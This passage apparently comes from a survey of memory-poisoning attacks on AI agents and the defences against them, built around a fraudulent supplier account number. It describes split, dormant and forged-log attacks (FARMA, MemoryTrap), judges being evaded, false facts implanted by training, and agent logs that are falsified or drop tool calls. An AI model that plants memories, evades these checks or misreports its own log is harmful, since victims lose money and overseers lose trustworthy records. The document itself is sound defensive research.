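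The approval step has a similar weakness. An employee who sees the question "Pay €18,400 to account 4471?" recognises the supplier and the amount and may well click yes. The approval would be a more meaningful check if the question also stated that the account number is new, that it came from a website, and which account the firm used last time. Xu and colleagues' main threat model excludes attacks that trick a user into giving a genuine confirmation, and they haven't measured whether users tire of being asked. Users might tire quickly, because the firewall requires a recorded confirmation for every email, deletion and payment.

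Jiang and colleagues build their design, PerMIT, around this decision. The model that plans and acts never sees untrusted text. It gets only a reference to the stored item, and a separate model with no access to tools reads the item itself. Before a value is released, the user or another model must approve it on a screen that shows the value, the user's original instruction and the source. They proved that a sensitive tool receives only values the user has typed or approved for that tool, and a proof checker confirmed this for runs of any length by a single user. The proof assumes that approval means the user really intends that value for that tool. This assumption fails if an employee approves a value without paying attention, even though the software's rules have been followed.

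PerMIT also requires fewer approvals, which creates a risk: once someone approves account 4471 for the payment tool, the agent can use it there again for any amount and any purpose. Louck's approvals expire after one payment, which is safer but means someone must approve every invoice.

A planted memory can also influence an action without supplying any value in it. The outsider might post a notice that the supplier will cancel all orders unless customers pay today. If the agent then tries to pay a real invoice early, to the correct account, Louck's procedure allows the payment because no untrusted memory lies behind the account number. PerMIT covers this case better because the notice cannot reach the acting model until someone approves it, though an approved notice may still influence the agent.

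## Whether a planted memory can be recognised by its content

An action gate needs a record of where each memory came from, but many memories lack one. Suppose the small firm installs a gate today, and its purchasing agent already has two years of unlabelled notes, including "Supplier is paid at account 4471". The gate could block every action based on these notes, but that would make them nearly useless for payments. The firm would rather identify the notes that an outsider planted. For each note, it can examine the text, any metadata stored with it, and how the model that supposedly wrote it responds to it.

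### A judge that scores each entry

The simplest check is to give each entry to a language model, the "judge", and ask how malicious it looks. In Louck's version, the judge returns a score from 0 to 100, and the system blocks entries that reach a threshold. Louck tested it on three models with 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions, and varied the threshold:

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
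|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. The best setting that allowed every legitimate action still let 25.9% of attacks succeed.

Lowering the judge's threshold from 100 to 75 cut successful attacks by more than half with no loss of legitimate actions. But reducing the attack success rate further, from 25.9% to 3.7%, meant losing two-thirds of the legitimate actions.

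Some of this overlap would remain with any judge. The same six words can come from a genuine invoice or a hacked website, and a judge that gets only those words must give both notes the same score. *MemLineage* makes a similar argument about filters that inspect entries at retrieval.

Many planted notes do contain something odd, though, and then the choice of judge matters a lot. Louck also tried a judge on eight models with blatant and disguised attacks, and it cut the attacks' average success rate from 31.2% to 10.6%. On GPT-5-chat it flagged nothing. It stopped every attack on Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but while Opus 4.1 completed as many legitimate tasks as before, Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 96% to 81%. Each model judged the memories of an agent running on that same model, so the test doesn't show how well the best judge would have protected the others.

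Louck calls the judge's failure structural. That is right for notes with identical wording, but the 25.9% also depends on the three models he used, and a better judge might lower it.

### Entries that are harmless one at a time

An attacker can also split a message across several entries. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the first, a single entry contains the whole attack, such as a claim that a company's production system has moved to the attacker's address. In the second, the attacker mentions on separate occasions that the company has two systems, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. In the third, an entry, such as an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside mailbox, has no effect until a particular task comes up.

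The results below are averages over ten models. They give the share of cases in which the agent's later response matched what the attacker wanted:

| Defence | Single entry | Split across entries | Dormant until a task | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
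| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made before saving are weak against both split and dormant attacks. Their figures for the judge support this only for split attacks. The judge prevented 57% of the split attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 73% of single-entry attacks and 75% of dormant ones. This makes sense because an instruction to send financial reports to a stranger looks suspicious when the agent saves it, even if it won't take effect for weeks. An entry in a split attack may be only a remark that the new system is faster, which looks harmless on its own.

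A split attack fails unless the agent retrieves its pieces together. When entries were checked before being saved, 38.6% of the split attacks got into memory but failed at retrieval. When the agent retrieved all the pieces, it gave the attacker's answer 83.6% of the time.

The judge seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when there is no attack, from 94.4% to 93.8% on the benchmark. But those runs left out the planted update without replacing it with a genuine one, so they don't measure how often the judge would reject a supplier's real announcement of new bank details.

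### Comparing memories with each other

A judge could do better by looking at related entries together, as *A-MemGuard*, a defence presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), when the agent retrieves several memories, A-MemGuard works out the line of reasoning that each would lead to. It scores how far each line diverges from the rest and drops the memories behind the outliers. It also saves a "lesson" about each failure in a separate store, which the agent consults before later actions.

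*A-MemGuard* reports that this cut attack success by more than 95%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. If the purchasing agent had six old notes with the supplier's previous account number, a seventh note with 4471 would stand out, but so would a genuine new account number. If the firm had only one note about the supplier, there would be nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the comparison in that case and does not count the record as safe.

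Li and colleagues got weaker results when they ran A-MemGuard on MPBench as part of their SAFE-Mem tests. Attack success fell from 26.7% to 13.1% on GPT-5.6-terra but only from 49.8% to 41.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Using a language model to sanitise the memories worked less well, leaving attack success at 24.2% and 48.2% on the same two models. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival design, but they had no obvious reason to make A-MemGuard look good on one model and poor on the other.

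A comparison also fails if the planted entries outnumber the genuine ones. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) designed FARMA, an attack that exploits this by adding false entries to an agent's records of its own past decisions. The attacker writes three false log entries, for example stating that an earlier system has already validated a batch of patient data, then adds ten more that cite them as precedent. Each entry is a synthetic memory, because the checks never took place.

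FARMA succeeded against an agent that handles medical records in all 50 trials on each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard reduced FARMA's success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues accept that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant only a few entries, so these results don't contradict the 95% figure.

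### Metadata and signs of forgery

Mass repetition leaves traces outside the text. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for them in the metadata of the entries an agent has retrieved. Their program checks whether the entries share a writer, whether they arrived in a burst and whether the system wrote them in similar contexts. It flags batches with clear signs of coordination, passes clean ones, and uses a language model to judge only the borderline ones.

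Deshmukh and Das set the judge's threshold using a sample of *N* clean batches, so that the chance of flagging a new clean batch is at most

α + 1/(N + 1) ≈ 0.082

where α is the error rate they aim for. This is about one clean batch in twelve. The guarantee is an average, and it holds only if future clean batches resemble the sample.

One study tested 48 combinations of model, retrieval method and dataset against 12 attacks. The median share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. The metadata check made most of the detections. A judge looking at one entry at a time caught no attacks on Mistral-7B and 31% on Llama-3.1-70B, while the metadata check caught at least 93% on both models.

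These are good results for coordinated attacks, but the supplier note is a single entry from one web page, so it would show no burst. Its recorded writer is the purchasing agent, as it is for every other note in the store. MemShield also still depends on a source record. It makes good use of a partial one, but an attacker who can falsify the writer or the time can weaken it.

In FARMA the attacker does falsify the record, labelling each entry as the agent's own verified work. Karamchandani and colleagues' defence, SENTINEL, therefore looks for signs of forgery in the entry itself. Its main component checks for five:

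- **Wrong source.** The entry reads like the agent's own decision log but comes from outside.
- **False count.** It cites more earlier runs than the store contains.
- **Stock phrases.** It has an unusual number of expressions such as "established pattern".
- **Perfect record.** It claims something like 100% success over many runs.
- **Copied format.** It opens in a way typical of forged logs.

Each sign gets a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, and SENTINEL rejects the entry if

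F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) > 0.5

so at least three signs have to be present. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success from 100% to zero on the medical agent, from 52% to 6% on the question-answering agent and from 48% to zero on the shopping agent. It rejected none of 326 genuine entries, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

However, Karamchandani and colleagues drew the list of stock phrases from FARMA's own templates, so SENTINEL was tested on forgeries it was built to recognise. In their test with an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the entries, the component gave no significant protection. The false count is the most promising of the five signs because it compares a claim with something the system can verify, but an attacker can avoid that check by not citing a number.

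A signature check would stop many of these forgeries more simply, but SENTINEL would still help where a compromised plugin can write through the normal route. The supplier note has none of the five signs, so SENTINEL would accept it.

### Asking the model about its own past

A model may be able to tell whether it wrote a memory entry even when the entry's content doesn't show that it was planted. Research on this question mostly uses "prefilling", in which someone inserts words into a model's reply as if the model had produced them.

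*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments on this question that Anthropic first published in 2025. Claude reads a sentence and has to give the word that comes to mind. The experimenter forces the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asks whether Claude meant to say it. Claude usually replies that it was an accident.

Lindsey repeated the test after planting the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence. Claude then tended to accept the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Planting the pattern for an unrelated word, or planting the "bread" pattern after the forced answer, did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to consult some trace of what it was about to say, rather than only judging whether the word fits. The effect was strongest in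 Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. This result also means that someone with access to a model's internals can make it accept words it never chose as its own.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar result in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to "think of a food", prefilled the start of an answer about haggis, and then asked whether its answer had been prefilled. On five such topics, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56–99%. When they replaced the stored internal state for the question with the state from a request to describe the prefilled topic, such as haggis, the probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The swap lowered the probability even when made after the answer was complete, so the model apparently compares its answer with its stored intention only when asked.

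How often a model notices inserted text depends on the insertion method and how the model is asked about it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, took everyday preferences on which a model answers consistently, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertion in 9–35% of cases, depending on which of three methods was used, and never disowned its own text. The 9% appears to be for a complete false reply placed earlier in the conversation, the method closest to a planted memory. With the most helpful instructions, the model detected 95% of insertions into its written reasoning.

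Some of that skill comes from superficial clues. Claude models were more likely to detect inserted text when it was rewritten in another model's style, and less likely when it imitated their own. In one set of transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags left by the testing software. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on a coding test. When the researchers only told models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

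A model's denial is also weak evidence that nothing has been inserted. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the internal state of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked about them. The model reported 0.3% of them before reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and 39.9% afterwards, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It had carried signs of the planted concept even while denying it.

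None of these experiments used a memory from an earlier session. Most assistants don't keep their internal state between sessions, and the entry comes back as plain text. The model has no stored intention to compare it with, so it has to judge the entry by its style and plausibility.

For the supplier note, even a perfect answer would be of no use, because the purchasing agent really did write it.

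### Facts trained into the weights

A false fact can also be trained into the model itself. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer writes a detailed description of a world in which some claim is true, uses a language model to generate thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers set in that world, and trains the target model on them. The method also has legitimate uses. For example, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on documents about the written specification of how they should behave substantially reduces harmful behaviour by agents.

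Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold false facts implanted by training. They implanted 24 such facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents per fact mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The trained model used 450°F when writing software for a smart oven, and the false belief also affected its answers to indirect questions, such as what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.

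The models kept most of these beliefs when directly challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. In a separate test on another model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The models held the least plausible beliefs less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

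Models gave up facts supplied in the prompt, where memory entries normally end up, much more easily than trained facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way of training models to accept facts from the prompt more fully, but the models still gave up those beliefs under repeated push-back. It is therefore probably easier to argue a model out of a planted memory entry than a trained fact, though this only helps if someone challenges the entry.

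Putting a warning in training documents may not attach a source to the fact a model learns from them. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents that call a claim false come to believe the claim. According to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents were presented as fiction or as the work of an unreliable source. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran was an Olympic sprint champion. Adding the correct fact, in this case that Noah Lyles had won the 100 metres, worked better, but models still expressed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time on average.

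The form of the warning may matter. In an informal experiment described in *gabeorosan's shortform*, stating plainly that the document was false did little to reduce belief, but attributing it to a known fiction writer or quoting an expert who denied the claim reduced belief significantly. Even so, such a warning affects what the model learns and does not stay attached to the fact as a label that software could later read.

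An auditor could instead look for implanted facts inside the model. Slocum and colleagues first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. It mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. They then built a stricter probe for a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted. It caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible. It missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five merely conceivable false claims about earlier events. A supplier's account number would be at least as plausible as these, since the model has no basis for predicting any particular number.

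Comparing the trained model with its earlier version can also help identify planted content. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference in internal activity between the two reveals what the extra training was about. Using fewer synthetic documents or mixing in unrelated text makes these traces fainter, but can also weaken the implanted belief. The comparison requires a copy of the earlier model, which an outside auditor may not have. It also identifies only the subject of the training, not the particular document that taught the model the fact.

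Inspecting the training data is more direct if the developer has kept it, but a search for false statements can miss how much harm they will do. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model the same 12 false facts. One set of documents instructs the model to assert the fact, and the other describes a world where it is true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the instructions caused more misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what developers intend. Screens for harmful content could not tell the two sets apart. One detector did respond to the false facts, but it did not indicate which set would cause more misalignment.

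## Investigating and repairing a memory after the event

Suppose the firm had no action gate and the €18,400 went to account 4471. Two weeks later, the supplier calls to ask where its money is. The bank may be able to recall the payment, but repairing the agent's memory will not recover the money. The firm still needs to find out how the account number got into memory and remove it, along with anything the agent derived from it. It also needs to keep enough evidence to argue with the supplier or an insurer about who bears the loss.

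### Tracing the payment back to the web page

The investigation starts with finding the entry that led to the payment. Searching the memory for "4471" would find the notes that contain the number now, but it wouldn't show which of them the agent read before it paid. For that, the firm needs a record of what the agent retrieved at the time. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method based on such records, which link each memory to the claims, plans and actions that depended on it. The method starts from a memory that someone has already identified as faulty, so the firm has to identify it first.

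The agent may also have read an entry without relying on it. Wang and colleagues mark a link as only a "candidate" when content may have flowed from an item to a conclusion but nobody has recorded that the item supports it. In the supplier's case, the connection is fairly clear because the account number appears in both the note and the payment. If the planted text had only led the agent to pay early, there would be no matching detail. The firm could then disconnect the payment tool, rerun the request with and without the suspect note, and compare the results. This would be decent evidence if the provider hasn't changed the model since the original run.

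The note's parent field points to the saved web page. Without that field, the firm would have to guess the source by comparing the time the note was written with the browser tool's log.

### Finding what the agent made from the note

By the time the supplier calls, the agent may have copied the account number into a monthly digest and a procedure for paying this supplier. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, define the full set of affected entries as

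Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

where Φ is the set of bad entries and Anc(o) contains everything from which entry *o* descends. The set therefore includes the bad entries and every entry with a bad ancestor.

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent recovers when a cleanup removes harmful skills but leaves the later skills derived from them. Their agent worked on 50 command-line tasks over five rounds and wrote reusable skills after each round while able to see its earlier ones. Its success rate rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, then fell to 50% in the fifth, when it had 179 skills. Removing eight harmful skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Also removing the skills derived from them raised the recovery to 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 unrecovered. One faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions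 of code had shaped two later skills. After the researchers removed the faulty skill, the other two still caused failures on four of seven related tasks in a separate test set.

Each success rate comes from about 150 runs, so 1.7 points is two or three runs and 6.7 points is ten. The direction of the effects makes sense, but another experiment could easily produce different sizes. Shang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no later cleanup can restore the earlier state. Restoring a saved copy of the skills from round three should bring back the 62%, though the agent would lose anything useful it had learned since. Their case for checking skills before use is stronger, because with such checks the agent reached 72% with only 37 skills.

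The limits of a descendant set are also hard to define. Shang and colleagues count any skill the agent wrote while the source was in view, but this agent had all its skills in view. Under a literal reading of their rule, everything it wrote after the first bad skill would be a descendant.

Ameur and colleagues compared this strict rule with a narrower one that counts only the three items in view that are closest in meaning to the new entry. They planted 35 secrets in conversations, then asked the system to forget them. The narrower rule deleted 56 items but left the topic of three secrets readable in derived memories. The strict rule left nothing about the secrets readable but deleted 526 items. A firm that wants to be sure it has removed every trace of account 4471 will also have to delete many notes that contain no trace of it.

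### Removing, restoring and checking

The firm can repair the memory selectively by removing the affected entries, keeping whatever has independent support, and having the agent redo the affected steps. If the monthly digest covers forty other invoices, the agent can rewrite it from the remaining material. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* reports that this method gave the best immediate recovery in tests on shopping, travel and customer support. But faults recurred more often than when the agent recomputed more of its work, especially if the original problem was an outdated memory. The method also depends on accurate links, since missing links leave bad entries in place and false ones lead the firm to remove good entries.

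Alternatively, the firm can restore a snapshot from before the agent read the page. Lin and colleagues note that this doesn't require a lineage for each entry, so it would suit a firm that never recorded one. It does lose everything the agent has learned since, and it can bring back data that someone has asked the firm to delete in the meantime. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

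where *L* is the part of memory in active use, *Mₜ₀* is the state at the earlier time *t₀*, and *Pₜ* applies the deletions and access rules in force now. The restored memory is the old one without anything the firm has since had to delete or restrict.

A search that no longer finds "4471" is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the number may remain in a summary the search doesn't return. Lin and colleagues describe AfterDeleteBench, a test that compares a system that saw some information and then deleted it with one that never saw it. The firm could make the same comparison by disabling payments and giving the next ten invoices to two copies of its agent, one repaired and one that never saw the number. It should also check any sessions that are still open, since their plans and cached state may contain the number. If the website still lists account 4471, the agent may read the page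 again and save a new note.

### What a log cannot show

Suppose the insurer now asks the firm to show that this was the only payment affected. The firm produces the agent's signed, hash-chained log, and every check passes.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why signed log entries are not enough, using the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log passes its checks and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a separate system that all outgoing mail must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signatures authenticate only the three logged entries, so they provide no information about the fourth email.

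Zhao's proof compares two possible histories. In the first, every action followed the rules. The second adds one action that broke them, which the operator left out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so a method that reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both. If that verdict is "compliant", it is wrong about the second history. An outside copy of the log's fingerprint doesn't help, because the missing action never entered the log. So even an unaltered log can't show that it is complete if only the audited party writes it.

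A breach is easier to prove than compliance. One email without the required approval proves a breach, provided the approval log is complete for that period.

Zhao invented the email case for teaching, but Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found the same problem in working software. They made an agent program falsify its own log in 28 runs, either by leaving out a reply from the model or by adding a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check every time. Logs can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. In one set of runs, an unmodified coding agent called SWE-agent omitted tool calls from its log 19 times out of 28.

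Comparing a log with a second record detects alterations more reliably than reading the log carefully. One AI reader spotted 49% of subtle alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean logs. Another spotted 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of clean logs. Dai and colleagues instead compared the log with a ledger of what passed to and from the model, kept outside the agent program. In one test, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean logs.

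The second record has to come from someone the other side has reason to trust. Zhao's model counts a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. That may satisfy an internal auditor, but the supplier would have little reason to accept it. For payments, the bank's statements are better. For memory, the model's provider could supply a second record, because the notes an agent retrieves reach the model as part of its input. In the same tests, the provider's stored copies of the calls all matched the researchers' ledger exactly. Those copies would not include notes that the agent saved but never retrieved.

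### Recording the facts in dispute

A complete and honest log can still leave the dispute unresolved. Suppose it contains these two lines:

- 14:02, read note 812.
- 14:03, paid €18,400, permitted.

The insurer wants to know whether an outsider's text determined where the money went, and these lines don't contain the answer.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for yes-or-no questions about specific events. A record can answer such a question only if it includes both the legally relevant category of each event and the relation between them. For the payment, the category is "outside material", and the relation is the path of the account number from the page to the note and then to the payment. Janssen applies the criterion to four other questions:

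| Question | What a plain list of actions lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The type of data, and whether the channel led outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether information one agent read reached a message another agent sent |
| Was an agent's delegated authority valid when used? | Its scope and duration, and whether anyone had revoked it |

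In the information-barrier example, one agent reads confidential papers about a deal and another messages a trading desk. Each action is permitted on its own, so checking the logged actions one at a time will show no breach.

The criterion is nearly true by definition, since no one can settle a fact from a record that contains no information about it. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if agents' records already included categories and relations. A planned experiment would ask panels of experts to judge the same cases from a plain log, a log with links between events, and a log with both links and categories, but Janssen reports no results.

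Recording links seems more urgent than assigning categories when a firm designs its records. If the firm keeps the web page, a lawyer can classify it later, even under a category nobody had considered when the agent read it. But a link that the software failed to record may be impossible to reconstruct, because the same note could have come from several sources.

### When someone marks the account as verified

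Suppose an employee had changed the status of account 4471 from "unconfirmed" to "verified" before the payment. The firm might have the web page and the new status but no record of why the employee made the change. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out what a record should preserve when someone settles an open claim and other people start to rely on the result. The record must be true, and a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the status, see its limits, repeat the decision or see why that is impossible, and challenge it.

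Brandes derives ten questions from these requirements. If the firm had checked the account properly, its record might have looked like this:

| Question | Possible answer for account 4471 |
|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | The purchasing agent noted that the supplier is paid at account 4471 |
| Why was it unsettled? | Earlier invoices gave a different account |
| What was the evidence? | The saved web page, old invoices and notes of a phone call |
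| Who decided? | An accounts clerk |
| Which rule applied, and how? | New accounts need confirmation through a number already on file, so the clerk called it |
| What is the status, and where and how long does it apply? | Verified for this supplier's invoices for 12 months |
| What does the status not establish? | That anything else on the website is correct |
| What must remain true? | The supplier still uses the account |
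| Can someone repeat the decision? | They can compare the invoices again, but not repeat the original call |
| How can someone challenge it? | The supplier can write to the head of accounts |

This would be excessive for most notes, but a change of bank details is rare and risky enough to justify it. The clerk should complete the record when making the decision, because if the clerk writes it after the supplier complains, nobody can tell whether it is an excuse.

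Automatic checks are of limited help. Brandes made 164 copies of three made-up records, each with one defect. The basic format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route for a challenge were blank. Brandes added stricter checks that catch such gaps, but a false record can still pass all of them, such as one that reports a phone call the clerk never made.

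Brandes tested the questions on a format designed by others, the European Union's public database of reasons that online platforms give for restricting content. The format covers four of the ten questions fully, two partly and four not at all. Of 25 real statements, only two addressed any of those last four questions in their free text. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact counts are tentative.

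### Keeping evidence while deleting personal data

An investigator wants the firm to keep old pages, notes and versions, but people may have a legal right to have the personal data in some of them erased. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. The assistant saves the code as a fact and in a daily summary, then uses the summary to write a profile. Deleting Alice's message leaves the code in all three entries, and perhaps in backups too.

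Audit records can make this worse. mem0 copies the text of each deleted memory into a history file. Ameur and colleagues used its delete function on memories containing three secrets. No active memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in the history files. *MemLineage* also keeps deleted items in its log, which helps an investigator but defeats the purpose of Alice's request.

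Provenance can also help with deletion, because it identifies the entries derived from Alice's message. Ameur and colleagues use it this way in a system called LinEra, which encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of its parents. For a derived entry *o* with parents *p₁* to *pₘ*, the key is, slightly simplified,

kₒ = HKDF(kₚ₁ ‖ … ‖ kₚₘ ‖ F(S, tₒ))

Here HKDF is a standard function for producing keys, and F(S, tₒ) is a value computed from the system's secret *S* and the entry's tag *tₒ*. To forget Alice's message, the system changes *S* so that nobody can compute the message's key again. Nobody can then compute the keys of its descendants either, so those entries become unreadable everywhere, including in backups.

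In a test with 71 planted secrets, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own key, and none with LinEra. LinEra cannot erase copies that have already left the system, or the same fact in a message that nobody has asked it to erase.

This security comes from the strict rule, which treats everything in view as a parent. If an entry has *f* source messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the entry survives with a probability of about

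(1 − p)ᶠ

When users delete 1% of messages, a memory entry with four sources survives 96% of the time, but one with 100 sources survives 37% of the time. In the tests, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time. Summarising a few messages at a time is therefore a sensible default for a system that is likely to receive deletion requests. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving material restored the agent's accuracy on questions it should still have been able to answer.

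LinEra leaves the links between entries readable after it erases their content. If the firm also keeps a payment record and a label identifying the web page as external, it can still show that outside material led to the payment, but not that the page listed account 4471. The software has to save the label before the erasure because a lawyer can't classify the page afterward. The remaining links can be sensitive, since they reveal when Alice sent a message and how many memories the agent made from it.

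Keeping only a hash of the deleted text is risky when the text is short. A five-digit door code has 100,000 possible values, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The firm could mix a long random value into the hash and delete that value along with the text. This would prevent guessing, but nobody could use the hash to check a surviving copy.

Another option is to keep a small evidence store under a separate key, let only investigators access it, and destroy the key on a fixed date. Lin and colleagues would likewise give auditors fuller provenance than ordinary users see, while still applying erasure rules to the retained audit data. Zhao recommends that any second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim. For a payment, these might be the account, amount, time, entry number and source label.

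This option postpones the erasure of whatever is in the store, which the law may not always allow. But if the firm erases everything on request, a fraudster can destroy the evidence by submitting a convincing request. When the supplier calls about the missing €18,400, the firm should first move the saved web page and the relevant log entries into the evidence store, before routine deletion reaches them.

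## Who should have to name the source

The firm can move the saved web page into its evidence store only if some piece of software saved the page in the first place. Several parties could have arranged this, or could have identified the source of account 4471 in another way. They differ in what they knew when the agent wrote its note and in what they could prove afterwards:

| Party | What it knows at the time | What it can prove later | What it would cost to require more |
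|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider who posted the number | Who they are, and that the number is false | Everything, but has no reason to | Little for an honest business, while a fraudster will ignore the rule |
| The employee (user) | Nothing, because the agent saved the note unprompted | What they typed, if the chat survives | Attention to every note the agent saves |
| The browser tool's operator | The address, the time and the whole page | What the page contained, if it kept a copy | Storage, and a record of what its customers read |
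| The memory provider | The note, the account that wrote it and anything else the agent's software sends | When the note appeared and whether it changed | Little for a source field, more for saved pages and lineage |
| The firm (deployer) | Which tools the agent has and what it may pay for | Its own rules, approvals and old invoices | Staff time, or better software |
| The model developer | How readily the model drops sources, but not this note unless it also runs the model | Test results, and stored calls if it runs the model | Retraining or new defaults, spread over all customers |
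| The agent | The whole page, while it is in the context | Very little after the session ends | A few more words per note |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both the model developer and the memory provider for ChatGPT.

The agent can see the page when it writes the note, but it can't reliably identify the source later. In its report on the "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft suggests that users ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This can help if the memory store kept the real source. If the store lists a company's slogan as the user's preference, the assistant will probably reply that the user prefers that company.

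### The party that can record it most cheaply

The argument for putting the duty on the platform has five steps:

1. If nobody records a source when the system writes an entry, it may be impossible to recover later.
2. The platform's software already has the channel, the time and often the address of the page.
3. Saving them costs almost nothing, since even a signed write takes a fraction of a millisecond.
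4. When several parties could prevent a loss, the one that can do so most cheaply should have to.
5. The platform should therefore record the source.

The word "platform" is the weak point because it can cover several companies. If the firm's agent sends only the sentence "Supplier is paid at account 4471" to an outside memory service, the service doesn't receive the page's address. The agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, has that address. FIDES works at the framework level. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, its middleware carries trust labels along with the content and checks them before each tool call, regardless of the model's output. If only memory providers had to name the source, the rule could miss the company best able to do so.

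The cost estimate is also too low. A label alone is of limited use, so someone has to store the pages, protect them and handle deletion requests. Anyone with access to a log of every page an agent has read can also learn a good deal about the people the agent works for.

Who should bear the loss depends on more than how easily the source can be recorded. If the platform had labelled the note "from a web page, unconfirmed" and the firm had paid without checking, it would be hard to blame the platform.

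Microsoft accepts much of the argument in *Guarding AI memory* (2026). One of its principles is that a service should write a memory only if the memory reflects the user's legitimate intent and carries clear metadata about where it came from. Microsoft 365 Copilot currently does less than this. It filters out suspected planted instructions before saving, compares explicit memory writes with what the user intended, and records memory updates in the customer's audit log. Microsoft says it aims to trace a memory from the source document to its later effects. An audit entry that showed only when a memory changed would help the firm find the supplier note but not the web page.

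Some problems can be fixed only by the developer. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the security nonprofit OWASP, describes MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code. A programmer copied a code repository and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing packages, and malicious content then reached the agent's memory, configuration and system prompt. Each step looked like ordinary work. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt. This closed the route for everyone who installed the new version, which individual programmers could not have done by being careful.

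### The party that gains from the entry

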